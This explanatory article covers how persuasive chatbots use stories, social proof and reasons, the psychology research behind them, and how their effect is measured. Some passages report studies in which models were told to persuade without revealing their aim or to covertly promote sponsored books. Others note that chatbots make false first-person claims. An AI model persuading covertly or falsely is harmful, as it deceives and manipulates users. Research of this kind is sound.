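# How conversational agents persuade people with examples, social proof and reasons

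## What a persuasive conversational agent does

A persuasive conversational agent is a dialogue system meant to change what a person believes, chooses or does. It is typically a chatbot that exchanges typed messages with one person at a time. Researchers also call it a "persuasive dialogue system" or, in the survey *The future of cognitive strategy-enhanced persuasive dialogue agents*, a "persuasive dialogue agent". The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) mention earlier systems for law, car sales and tutoring.

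A persuader tries to persuade another person, the persuadee. Wang and colleagues used these terms for pairs of human volunteers, one of whom asked the other to give to charity. When the persuader is a conversational agent, a charity, a shop or a campaign sets its goal. Saying that the agent "tries" to do something means only that it has been given that goal, whether or not the program wants anything.

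A persuader aims to change one specific person's attitude or decision, whereas in a negotiation, as Wang and colleagues point out, both sides move until they agree. Persuasion also leaves that person free to refuse. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it as influence on a belief or action that a person can at least in theory resist. This definition includes manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

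### One request in four wordings

Suppose that someone has just finished an online survey and earned two dollars. Before the money arrives, a chatbot asks for fifty cents of it on behalf of a charity that runs village schools. (The charity, the people and the figures are all fictional.) The chatbot could make the request bare, or put one or two sentences in front of it:

- Bare: "Would you like to give 50 cents of your payment to the Village Schools Fund?"
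- With a personal story: "Grace was nine when the fund opened a school in her village. She is now training as a nurse. Would you like to give 50 cents?"
- With a statement about other people: "Seven in ten people who took this survey gave something. Would you like to give 50 cents?"
- With a reason: "Fifty cents buys an exercise book and two pencils, and our schools run out of both before the end of term. Would you like to give 50 cents?"

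Grace's story is an example, a single case that the persuader offers as a guide. Psychologists often call it an "exemplar". The persuader leaves the persuadee to draw the general lesson. The case can be a beneficiary, like Grace, or a donor, as in a sample line from Wang and colleagues, "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with charity donations". It can also be the persuader's own conduct, as in "I will match your donation", which they call self-modeling. An example need not be vivid or long. In *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History* (2019), the entire sample for a personal story is "I donated 1 dollar to this charity before."

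The line about seven in ten survey-takers is social proof, an appeal to what other people, usually many people or similar people, think or do. Some researchers call it a norms appeal. The fictional line relies on both numbers and similarity, since the donors took the same survey as the persuadee. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of a chatbot that recommends books, counts a book's popularity as social proof only when the chatbot cites it as a reason to read the book. An average rating reported as a neutral fact beside a title would not qualify on its own, but a sentence urging the shopper to find out why thousands of readers loved the book would.

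A justification is a reason or piece of evidence that supports a recommendation or a claim. Telling someone that fifty cents will buy the exercise book and pencils is a justification for giving the fifty cents. Telling them that outside auditors check the charity's accounts every year could support a claim about the charity. Wang and colleagues call the first a logical appeal and the second a credibility appeal, but both are justifications as defined here.

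The three categories overlap, however carefully they are defined. "Seven in ten people gave" is both social proof and evidence. Some of those donors may have known the charity or looked it up, so a persuadee could reasonably infer that it is probably not a fraud. Someone else might read the same sentence and give to avoid being the odd one out, and the wording alone doesn't show which happened. Grace's story is also evidence, but it is weak, because one pupil who did well is a poor guide to how the rest fared. A story about one named donor, Daniel, who took the survey last month and gave fifty cents, is an example that also reports another person's behaviour. An example like this becomes social proof somewhere between one donor and seven in ten people, but no definition fixes the exact point.

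Researchers who sort real messages have the same trouble. Wang and colleagues' scheme covers ten donation strategies but has no category for social proof. They class a line suggesting that "many others will do the same" as foot-in-the-door, the tactic of opening with a small request. They class a factual claim, that millions of Syrian children live with the threat of violence, as an appeal to emotion. So before comparing two experiments that both test "stories" against "facts", it helps to read the sentences each one used.

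None of the definitions requires the sentence to be true. A claim of "seven in ten" counts as social proof even if the real figure is two in ten. Salvi and colleagues therefore track accuracy separately, with one category for plausible claims that nobody could verify from the book catalogue and another for claims that the catalogue contradicts. First-person examples raise a further problem. "I will match your donation" is a promise when a human writes it, but not when a chatbot does, unless somebody has set money aside to honour it. A chatbot also has no brother, so its story about exchanging birthday gifts with one is false.

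### Prepared lines and written instructions

Developers build these agents in two main ways. A scripted agent chooses from lines that people wrote beforehand, while a language-model agent writes new text guided by a written instruction.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, give a full account of a scripted agent. Their chatbot, Jessie, asked people to give part of a two-dollar task payment to the charity Save the Children. At every turn it went through the same steps. First it sorted the person's message into one of fourteen categories, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the organisation, using a classifier that the team had trained on earlier human conversations and then patched with hand-written rules. Next it looked up its own move in a fixed agenda. After a greeting, and in most versions a few questions, the agenda ran through a set series of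 appeals:

1. the charity's credentials
2. an emotional appeal
3. a logical appeal
4. the persuader's own intention to give
5. a request for a small amount
6. a personal story

Certain messages made Jessie move to a different point in the agenda. If the classifier detected that the person had agreed to donate, Jessie asked how much they would give, asked whether they would consider giving more, confirmed the sum and said goodbye. If it detected a question about the charity, Jessie answered and then returned to the agenda.

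The last step was to turn the chosen move into words. Jessie used fixed templates for its opening questions, so that everyone in the same version of the experiment read the same wording. For its appeals, it searched sentences that human persuaders had typed in the earlier study. The program compared the person's latest message with the words that had come just before each stored sentence, giving more weight to rare words. It then picked one of the three closest matches at random. In a sample conversation that the team published, the chatbot wrote that it was unsure what it would do if it were raising its kids in Syria, because it was reusing a sentence that a human volunteer had typed.

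A scripted agent has the advantage that researchers can read everything it could write before anyone talks to it. Its weak point is sorting people's replies, because if it misreads a refusal as something else, it keeps asking.

A large language model generates its replies instead of choosing from prepared ones. It has learned from a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation, piece by piece, of whatever text it receives. A developer steers it with a system prompt, an instruction in plain language that the persuadee normally does not see. At each turn, the software sends the model this prompt and the conversation so far, and the model generates the next message. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), the persuader is OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, which receives the dialogue history and a prompt about healthy eating. A second chatbot in the conversation plays a fellow persuadee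 who raises doubts. In some versions of the experiment, the software changes a few sentences of the second chatbot's instruction at the third turn so that it agrees with the persuader from then on and so provides social proof.

A strategy prompt is an instruction that names a persuasive approach for the model to use. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) began their prompts by telling the model to persuade a participant to sign a petition without revealing that aim. In one of their two experiments, they then added one of eight strategy prompts. One told the model to supply facts and expert findings about the issue, another to draw out empathy and outrage with vivid images, and another to help the person plan when and how to act. The last described all the other approaches and let the model choose among them. For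 a later experiment on donations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told the model to share concrete facts about what an individual gift achieves.

Salvi and colleagues gave their shopping agent much more latitude. Each time a shopper described what they wanted, a search tool returned five books, one with a hidden "sponsored" mark. In a few paragraphs of instructions that shoppers never saw, the researchers told the model to make that book significantly more attractive than the others and to think carefully about which strategies would work. The model had to write a description or rationale for each book and do its persuading there. The instructions did not name any particular strategy, such as citing a book's popularity, so the researchers had to analyse the transcripts afterwards to learn which strategies the model had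 used. In a neutral version of the agent, they told the model to ignore the mark.

An instruction controls a model less tightly than a script controls a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues wanted messages of about 51 words, to match the length that human debaters wrote, but some models consistently wrote too much and others too little. The team recalculated the target every day to bring the overall average to the intended length. If word counts vary from the instructions like this, we should expect content to vary too, so a strategy prompt influences what the persuadee reads but may not describe it accurately.

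### How a conversation differs from a leaflet

The Village Schools Fund could print any of its four requests on a leaflet, but every reader would get the same words, and those words might not cover a particular reader's doubt.

A conversational agent can ask people questions and use the answers to tailor its appeal, since a parent and a retired accountant may care about different things. Jessie's prepared questions included "Have you heard of Save the Children?" and "Do you have kids?" Companies that sell chatbots to political campaigns also use questions. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the head of one such company, Convos, says it guides its bots to introduce themselves briefly and then ask the voter a question. Usually a human writes the first text and the AI takes over once the voter replies.

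The agent can also answer objections. If the survey-taker asks "How much of that goes on salaries?", the agent can give the figure or change the subject to Grace. By asking, the survey-taker has revealed which justification was missing from the original request. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a system that receives replies can adjust a manipulative approach in real time and, over a long exchange, manipulate someone in steps too small to notice.

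How well an agent adapts depends a good deal on how its developers built it. In the sample conversation from Shi and colleagues, the user mentions giving to a local rescue mission and an animal shelter. Jessie doesn't use this information and asks its next stock question, "Are you aware of the dangerous situations children face in conflicted areas?" A language model receives such remarks as part of its input, so it can use them in its next appeal.

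Salvi and colleagues argue that when a chat agent is supposed to help shoppers as well as persuade them, there is no separate advertisement to skip, because the same model answers the question, selects the products and decides how to describe them. On a search page, sponsored results stand apart from the rest, so a shopper can scroll past them.

Adaptation makes it harder for researchers to isolate the effect of a particular message. Everyone who picks up a leaflet reads the same story, but two people who talk to a language model under the same strategy prompt read different messages, partly because of what they themselves wrote. An experiment that instructs a model to tell stories therefore measures the effect of that instruction, which is not quite the effect of any particular story.

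### Changing a belief, a choice or an action

A chatbot might convince a person that the Village Schools Fund does good work, which is a change of belief, or more broadly of attitude. The person might pick the fund over another charity when the survey offers both, which is a change of choice. Or they might donate fifty cents they would otherwise have kept, which is an action. Each can easily happen without the others. Many people think well of charities they never give to, and someone may donate a small amount just to end the conversation.

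Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured three outcomes in a single session. Participants rated their support for a petition on a seven-point scale, chose whether a small charity payment went to the organisation behind the petition, to an alternative or to neither, and could sign the real petition with their name and email address. Researchers call the rating an attitude outcome because it measures what people say they think, and call the payment and the signature behavioural outcomes because they measure what people do.

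People may agree to something in the chat and then not do it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues had participants enter their final donation privately after the conversation ended, and noted that the amount could differ from what they had promised Jessie.

Researchers have tested persuasive agents that ask participants to donate part of their pay to charity, recommend better eating habits, steer shoppers towards particular books, and argue for policies and petitions. In the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of political campaigns were texting voters through AI chatbots, sometimes to hear their views and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia.

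## Why examples, other people's behaviour and reasons should persuade

Before anyone built examples, social proof and reasons into chatbots, psychologists had theories about why they persuade people, and tested those theories with newspaper reports, hotel signs and strangers at a photocopier. Anyone who gives a chatbot Grace's story or the seven-in-ten line is assuming that the results carry over to a typed conversation. Some of the results are also weaker than is commonly believed.

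### Examples and memory

Exemplification theory explains the influence of a single case by how people remember. In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, Zillmann (2020) argues that concrete incidents compel attention and enter memory with little or no deliberate thought, and that emotional ones stay there for a long time. When people later judge a danger, they recall these incidents more easily than abstract information and so give them more weight, even though the abstract information is usually more reliable. Zillmann also expects this imbalance to grow over time.

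*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) describes a test using news reports about farmers. One version described only failing farms, while another mixed failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers of the one-sided version made the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, even though they had general information that could have corrected them. The error was still there one or two weeks later but had not grown.

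Newer work on memory fits the prediction about time better. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports experiments in which the average effect of a statistic on beliefs faded by 73% over a day, while the effect of a story faded by only 32%. A chatbot's stories should therefore have their clearest advantage over statistics when the person decides later, and a study that records the donation straight after the chat would miss that advantage.

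Stories also seem to resist correction, which matters for an agent that can invent them. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 online participants to guess what share of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies as good. Participants first saw one analyst's verdict, sometimes with a short story that pointed the same way. For half of the companies, they then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so they should have ignored it. Bare verdicts still moved guesses by about 1 percentage point, and verdicts with stories by 4.2 points. The extra effect disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone. So telling someone that the chatbot has no brother might not fully cancel the story about his birthday gifts. However, the leftover effect was small, and these stories were about the wrong company rather than made up.

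Whether stories or statistics persuade better depends partly on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (2015), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones), found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. It suggests this is because statistics, beliefs and attitudes mostly involve thinking, while stories and intentions involve more feeling. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) similarly found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, whereas the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances, such as whether the figures were local.

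Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuaded better than statistics when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or a problem that affects the reader personally. Statistics did better when engagement was low.

These results conflict when applied to the Village Schools Fund. The chatbot is meant to make people intend to give, which favours using Grace as an example. But schooling isn't a health issue and the need is somebody else's, which favours a statistic.

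### Other people's behaviour

The psychologist Robert Cialdini counts social proof among his principles of influence. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) explains that what most people do in a situation is evidence of what is likely to work there. Social proof should matter most when the situation is new or ambiguous, and when the other people resemble us or share our circumstances. The line "Seven in ten people who took this survey gave something" should therefore be most persuasive to a survey-taker who has never heard of the fund.

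In the most famous conformity experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), people compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were secretly working with the experimenter. According to *The power of social influence*, a later replication, six of these confederates gave their wrong answers aloud before the real participant spoke. The correct answers were obvious, and people who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the group, Asch reported, 123 participants went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials. According to *The Psychologist*, 76% of participants conformed at least once in twelve critical trials, and almost 11% did so ten times or more.

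These figures also mean that most answers were independent and that about a quarter of participants never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises textbook accounts for playing this down. It also points out that the strange task may have made some participants doubt their own eyes. If so, they were using the group as a source of information, not simply fearing disapproval. Later attempts to repeat Asch's results have had mixed success, as *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* notes.

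The distinction between information and disapproval matters for chatbots. Asch's participants had to contradict people sitting in the same room. Someone who reads that seven in ten strangers gave money will never meet those strangers, so the fear of standing out should be weaker and the message has to persuade mainly by informing. A chatbot could restore some of the pressure by adding other agents to the conversation, but *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* reviews studies in which people conformed to groups of robots only in some settings.

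Hotel signs are a closer comparison, because a guest reads them alone. Goldstein and colleagues randomly assigned 190 rooms in an American hotel to one of two signs. The standard sign asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. The other also mentioned the environment but added that almost 75% of guests took part. Towel reuse was 35.1% with the standard sign and 44.1% with the other, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In a second experiment, reuse was highest (49.3%) when the sign cited guests who had stayed in the same room, compared with 42.8% for the signs citing other groups, taken together, and 37.2% for the standard sign. A room's previous occupants are no better guides to towel use than the hotel's other guests, so people seem to have responded to a sense of closeness to those occupants as well as to the information.

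The result has not replicated well. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, repeated the test in two German hotels, with 724 and 204 observations. Standard and social-proof signs both worked better than no sign, but the social-proof signs did no better than the standard one. In the larger hotel, the same-room wording did worse than the wording about hotel guests in general. More than 82% of guests there reused their towels, which left little room for improvement. Still, the 75% figure should have surprised guests, since a separate group of local people had guessed 46% on average. Bohner and Schlüter also describe an American resort study in which the majority figure worked only when combined with a statement that guests thought saving energy was important.

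Statisticians then disagreed about how strong the evidence from these studies was. A 2016 analysis of seven of them reported a Bayes factor of 36.89, meaning the data were about 37 times more likely if the messages worked than if they did not. Carlsson and colleagues (2017) reject that figure. In their summary, *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016), they object that the method assumed one fixed effect across studies that differed too much, and they conclude that the evidence for the towel effect is weak at best. A developer who adds "seven in ten gave" to a request that already contains a reason should probably expect a small gain, and perhaps none.

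### Reasons, good and empty

An example can serve as a reason. In argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how well, an argument from example goes from a case to a general claim, for example that the fund's schools help children because one of them helped Grace. The strength of the argument depends on whether the story is true, whether Grace is typical of the pupils, and whether something unusual about her, such as a wealthy uncle, explains her success. The readers who saw only failing farms apparently did not ask whether those farms were typical, or gave the answer little weight.

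The elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking a message through, predicts when people will ask such questions. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) summarise it along with several rival theories in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*. People who are motivated and able to think take the central route and weigh the arguments. Everyone else takes the peripheral route and relies on surface cues, such as an attractive speaker, a sign that others agree or the number of arguments. Attitudes formed this way tend to be less stable.

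According to this model, a chatbot's justification can work in two ways, depending on how much attention people pay to it. Someone who cares about schools in poor countries will notice whether fifty cents buys an exercise book and two pencils, while someone who wants to finish the survey may notice only that the chatbot gave several reasons. The model also treats social proof as a peripheral cue, so it should have the most influence on people who are paying little attention.

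The best-known evidence that an empty reason can work comes from an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask 120 people who were about to make copies to let the experimenter go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some the empty reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at the machine, and the rest the reason "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

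| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours and comply if the request comes with something that looks like a reason. When the favour is large, they pay attention, and the reason has to be real. This predicts that almost any "because" will help a chatbot raise fifty cents, but that it will need a proper justification to ask for the whole two-dollar payment.

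The samples are too small to support that much. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 agreed without it, a difference of five people. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for small favours and not at all for large ones. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the gap between these two effects has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 19 points, so it could easily be chance. Gelman also criticises a business book and news coverage for leaving out the results for large favours and presenting "because" as a magic word.

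The closest thing to a replication contradicted the original result. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports four studies, three of them at copying machines, in which some people heard "because I don't want to wait" and others "because I feel really sick". Both requests have the form of a reason, so a person responding without thinking should treat them alike. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter just didn't want to wait. Two further studies also failed to reproduce the original result. Folkes did not use quite the same conditions, though, and Langer and colleagues replied that they had only ever claimed that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

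### Who is asking

All of these studies involved human requesters or printed messages, so applying them to chatbots requires an assumption about how people treat machines. One such assumption is called "computers are social actors". Vonschallen and colleagues describe a version by B. J. Fogg, a researcher on persuasive technology, in which a computer that shows signs of personality, emotion or a social role triggers automatic social responses. It can then use praise, similarity and returned favours much as a person can. If this is right, "I will match your donation" should work on people who know that a program wrote it.

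The persuasion knowledge model, by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, suggests why examples, other people's behaviour and reasons might not persuade. People learn over their lives how persuaders operate, and they combine this with what they know about the topic and the particular persuader. Once they recognise a tactic, they can discount it, but they may also decide that the request is fair and go along with it.

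The two theories differ most in their predictions about personal stories and claims of sympathy. The more human a chatbot seems, the more social responses it should trigger, but when people know they are talking to a program, a human-sounding line may also reveal the tactic. Noticing the tactic should weaken a checkable reason less, because someone who sees that the fund's chatbot is trying to persuade them can still find out what an exercise book costs.

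### Content or mere presence

The theories conflict most directly over how a justification works. Langer and colleagues argue that giving any reason is enough when little is at stake, whereas Folkes's results suggest that people consider the reason's content. The elaboration likelihood model allows for both, depending on how much thought the person gives the message. The related heuristic-systematic model also allows careful thinking and mental shortcuts to operate at the same time.

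The unimodel, which Vonschallen and colleagues also cover, replaces the two routes with a single process of reasoning. In this theory, people weigh both arguments and cues as evidence, as far as they are willing and able. "Seven in ten gave" and "fifty cents buys an exercise book" would then persuade in the same way, and an empty reason would help only if the persuadee mistook it for evidence.

Suppose the Village Schools Fund tried three requests: one with no reason, one that adds "because we are collecting donations", and one that gives the exercise book and pencils as the reason. If any reason persuades people, whatever it says, both versions with a reason should raise more than the bare request, and by the same amount. If the content matters, the empty reason should raise no more than the bare request. Langer and colleagues would expect the first result when the request is for fifty cents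 and the second when it is for two dollars. Researchers have since added, removed and changed reasons in conversations with chatbots, where the persuadee can ask questions, which was hardly possible at the photocopier. If a persuadee asks what the money is for, "because we are collecting donations" does not answer the question.

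## How persuasive effect is measured

Suppose 52% of survey-takers give fifty cents after the Village Schools Fund's chatbot tells them about exercise books and pencils. Some of them would have given anyway, so we can't tell from the 52% alone whether the chatbot worked. The persuasive effect is the difference between what people do after the conversation and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so researchers compare groups.

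### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large version of the standard experiment, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants first passed a short writing test, consented to a study that might involve talking to an AI, and gave some facts about themselves. Each then received one issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing.

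Participants were then randomly assigned to groups. Those in the persuasion groups chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. They had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average, the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same three statements again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them should come from the conversation or from chance. Researchers compare the groups because a person's answers can drift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. For example, someone who has just explained a view in writing may rate it differently the second time. If answers in the control group drift too, the comparison cancels out the drift.

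The starting score is still useful because people differ from one another far more than a nine-minute chat changes them. Adjusting for it removes much of the variation between people, which makes the estimate more precise. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, researchers have often avoided asking the question beforehand because it may prime people for what follows, make them want to look consistent, or hint at the right answer. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston as strong evidence of the gain in precision.

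Random assignment makes groups comparable, but the comparison can become biased if people drop out afterwards. For example, if a chatbot annoys the people it fails to persuade and they close the window, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group was. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, depending on the part of the study, and there was some sign that dropout differed between groups. The team repeated the analysis assuming that none of these participants had changed their minds, and the main results held.

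### Compared with what

The measured size of an effect depends on what the control group did. In one common design, the control group has no conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed most of the control group a video unrelated to politics. This comparison measures the effect of the whole conversation, including both the program's arguments and the experience of typing to an attentive program for several minutes.

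Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used an active control, in which the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject. Both groups talked to a chatbot, but only one was given an argument, so the difference between them should be due to the attempt to persuade.

Including a group that reads a fixed text helps show whether conversation persuades people more than a written message does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some people a 200-word persuasive message, and conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 percentage points with one model and 3.6 with another. The comparison isn't quite clean, because a nine-minute chat can also contain far more than 200 words.

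The fixed text can also be neutral. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read about ten political questions. People who read arguments that GPT-4 had tailored to them changed their views no more than people who read a neutral text. Without the neutral group, any change in the views of GPT-4's readers could have been mistaken for persuasion.

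Comparing a chatbot with a human persuader instead tests whether a campaign or charity would do better by replacing people with software. The result depends on who the chatbot is compared with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points but elite debaters by only 4.6. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

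Chen and colleagues used a campaign advert as their human comparison. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for a policy on college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 points, against 20.3 for the chatbots. This comparison can help a campaign decide where to spend its money, but it doesn't show whether chatbots argue better than people, since a short video and a seven-turn chat differ in many ways. For the other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier study, which fell to 5.9 when they reweighted that study's participants to resemble their own. The chatbots' 13.6 points exceeded both estimates, but the adjustment nearly doubled their lead.

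### A worked example

Suppose the Village Schools Fund recruits 800 survey-takers and splits them at random into two groups of 400. (All the figures are invented.) The persuasion group talks to the chatbot that gives the exercise book and pencils as its reason, and the control group talks to a chatbot about films. Everyone then sees the same donation page. In the control group 160 people (40%) give, compared with 208 (52%) in the persuasion group. The persuasive effect is the difference of 12 percentage points, or about one extra donor for every eight conversations with the persuasive chatbot. We can't tell from the data which donors would not have given otherwise.

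Another 800 people would have produced slightly different numbers. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{400} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{400}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 5 to about 19 points. If the fund repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people per arm and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2 to 26, and the fund couldn't rule out that the chatbot did nothing. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people.

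The same result can sound larger when it is stated as a relative increase. Since 52 is 30% more than 40, the fund could truthfully announce that its chatbot raised the number of donors by 30%. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation had a 2.9-point advantage over text, which is a relative advantage of 41%.

Even effects reported in percentage points may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues counted people as supporters or not, so their effect of 20.3 points means about 20 more supporters per hundred people. In their main measure, they counted a move from indifference to mild support in full, but a move from strong to mild opposition as no change. Hackenburg's two teams averaged scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a 10-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot. So a 20-point effect in one study and a 10-point effect in another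 don't show that the first chatbot was twice as persuasive.

### Separating a story from a reason

If the fund's chatbot tells Grace's story and also explains what fifty cents buys, a simple comparison with a control group can't show which of them worked. A two-by-two design can, because it gives different people every combination. Suppose the fund assigns 400 people to each of four versions and finds these shares of donors:

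| | No reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 40% | 52% |
| Story | 46% | 54% |

The story adds 6 points without the reason and 2 with it, an average of 4. The reason adds 12 points without the story and 8 with it, an average of 10. The interaction is the difference between the story's two effects, 2 minus 6, or −4 points. A negative interaction could mean that the story and the reason persuade some of the same people. A positive one could arise if the reason made the story more believable.

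Interactions are much harder to measure than average effects. With these 1,600 people, the 95% interval for the story's average effect runs from about −1 to 9 points, and the interval for the interaction from about −14 to 6. The fund would need about 6,400 people to measure the interaction as precisely as it has measured the average effect, whereas the photocopier study had only 120.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to train it to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations. The other was to have it draft at least 12 replies each time and have a second model choose the one most likely to persuade. They used a two-by-two design, in which some models had neither treatment, some had one and some had both. Choosing among drafts increased persuasion by 2.3 points. Imitation increased it by 0.3, which could easily be chance, and there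 was no sign that the two methods interacted. Testing only the combined version would not have shown how much each method contributed.

### Instructions and observed tactics

Writing a separate script for every combination takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead randomly assign each person a strategy prompt and let the model write the words. Because the assignment is random, a difference in outcomes between the groups is an effect of the prompt.

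The effect of a prompt may hold only for the model tested. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots given either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found most effective. Overall, the information prompt had no advantage. In their second experiment, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. These results are causal, but they don't support a general rule that telling a chatbot to use facts makes it more persuasive.

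The alternative is to read the transcripts and see which tactics appeared in the successful conversations. Chen and colleagues also did this, using GPT-5.2 to rate the presence of ten tactics from 1 to 5 in each of 4,790 conversations and checking a sample of 100 by hand. Conversations rated one step higher for urging the person to act, for instance by phoning a representative, had attitude shifts 0.38 points larger on a five-point scale, while those rated one step higher for rebutting the person had shifts 0.33 points smaller. Named sources and numbers made almost no difference.

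The persuadee's attitude can influence which tactics a chatbot uses. A chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the person has started to agree, and it has more to rebut when the person resists. The results therefore don't show that chatbots should call for action and avoid arguing. Chen and colleagues give the same warning and call their results associations. The associations hardly changed when they compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, which rules out differences between models as the explanation, but differences between persuadees, who write half of every conversation, could still explain them.

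The same thing could happen to the Village Schools Fund. Its chatbot may bring up Grace mainly when people ask about the children, and those people may already be inclined to give. Grace would then appear in many successful transcripts even if her story persuaded nobody.

Some evidence falls between these two kinds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims that models made under each of eight prompts. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade better, with a correlation of 0.76. Persuadees' moods can't explain this, because the prompts were assigned at random. However, the prompts differed in many ways besides the number of claims, and the correlation is uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. An experiment that changed only the number of claims would be more convincing.

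### What can distort the result

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Persuasion experiments seem especially prone to it, because participants answer questions about a position, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then answer the same questions again.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to fit what they think researchers want, by repeating five survey experiments with over 12,000 participants. Telling people the hypothesis did not change the results, according to the summary in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026). *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of work in experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that researchers can estimate limits on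 their size where doubts remain. However, many survey-takers may not read closely enough to act on a hint. A line about a hypothesis is also easier to ignore than a chatbot that has argued its case for ten minutes.

Questioning people again months later is a stronger check, because few would keep up a polite answer that long. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this with 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The team argues that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain such lasting effects. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 may all have been real changes of opinion that faded, but the follow-up can't rule out that some were politeness.

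Measuring persuasion in a single session can also overstate its lasting effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, whereas only 14% of the AI's effect remained in the longer follow-up. The models and issues differed, so the two figures don't show how a single effect fades over time.

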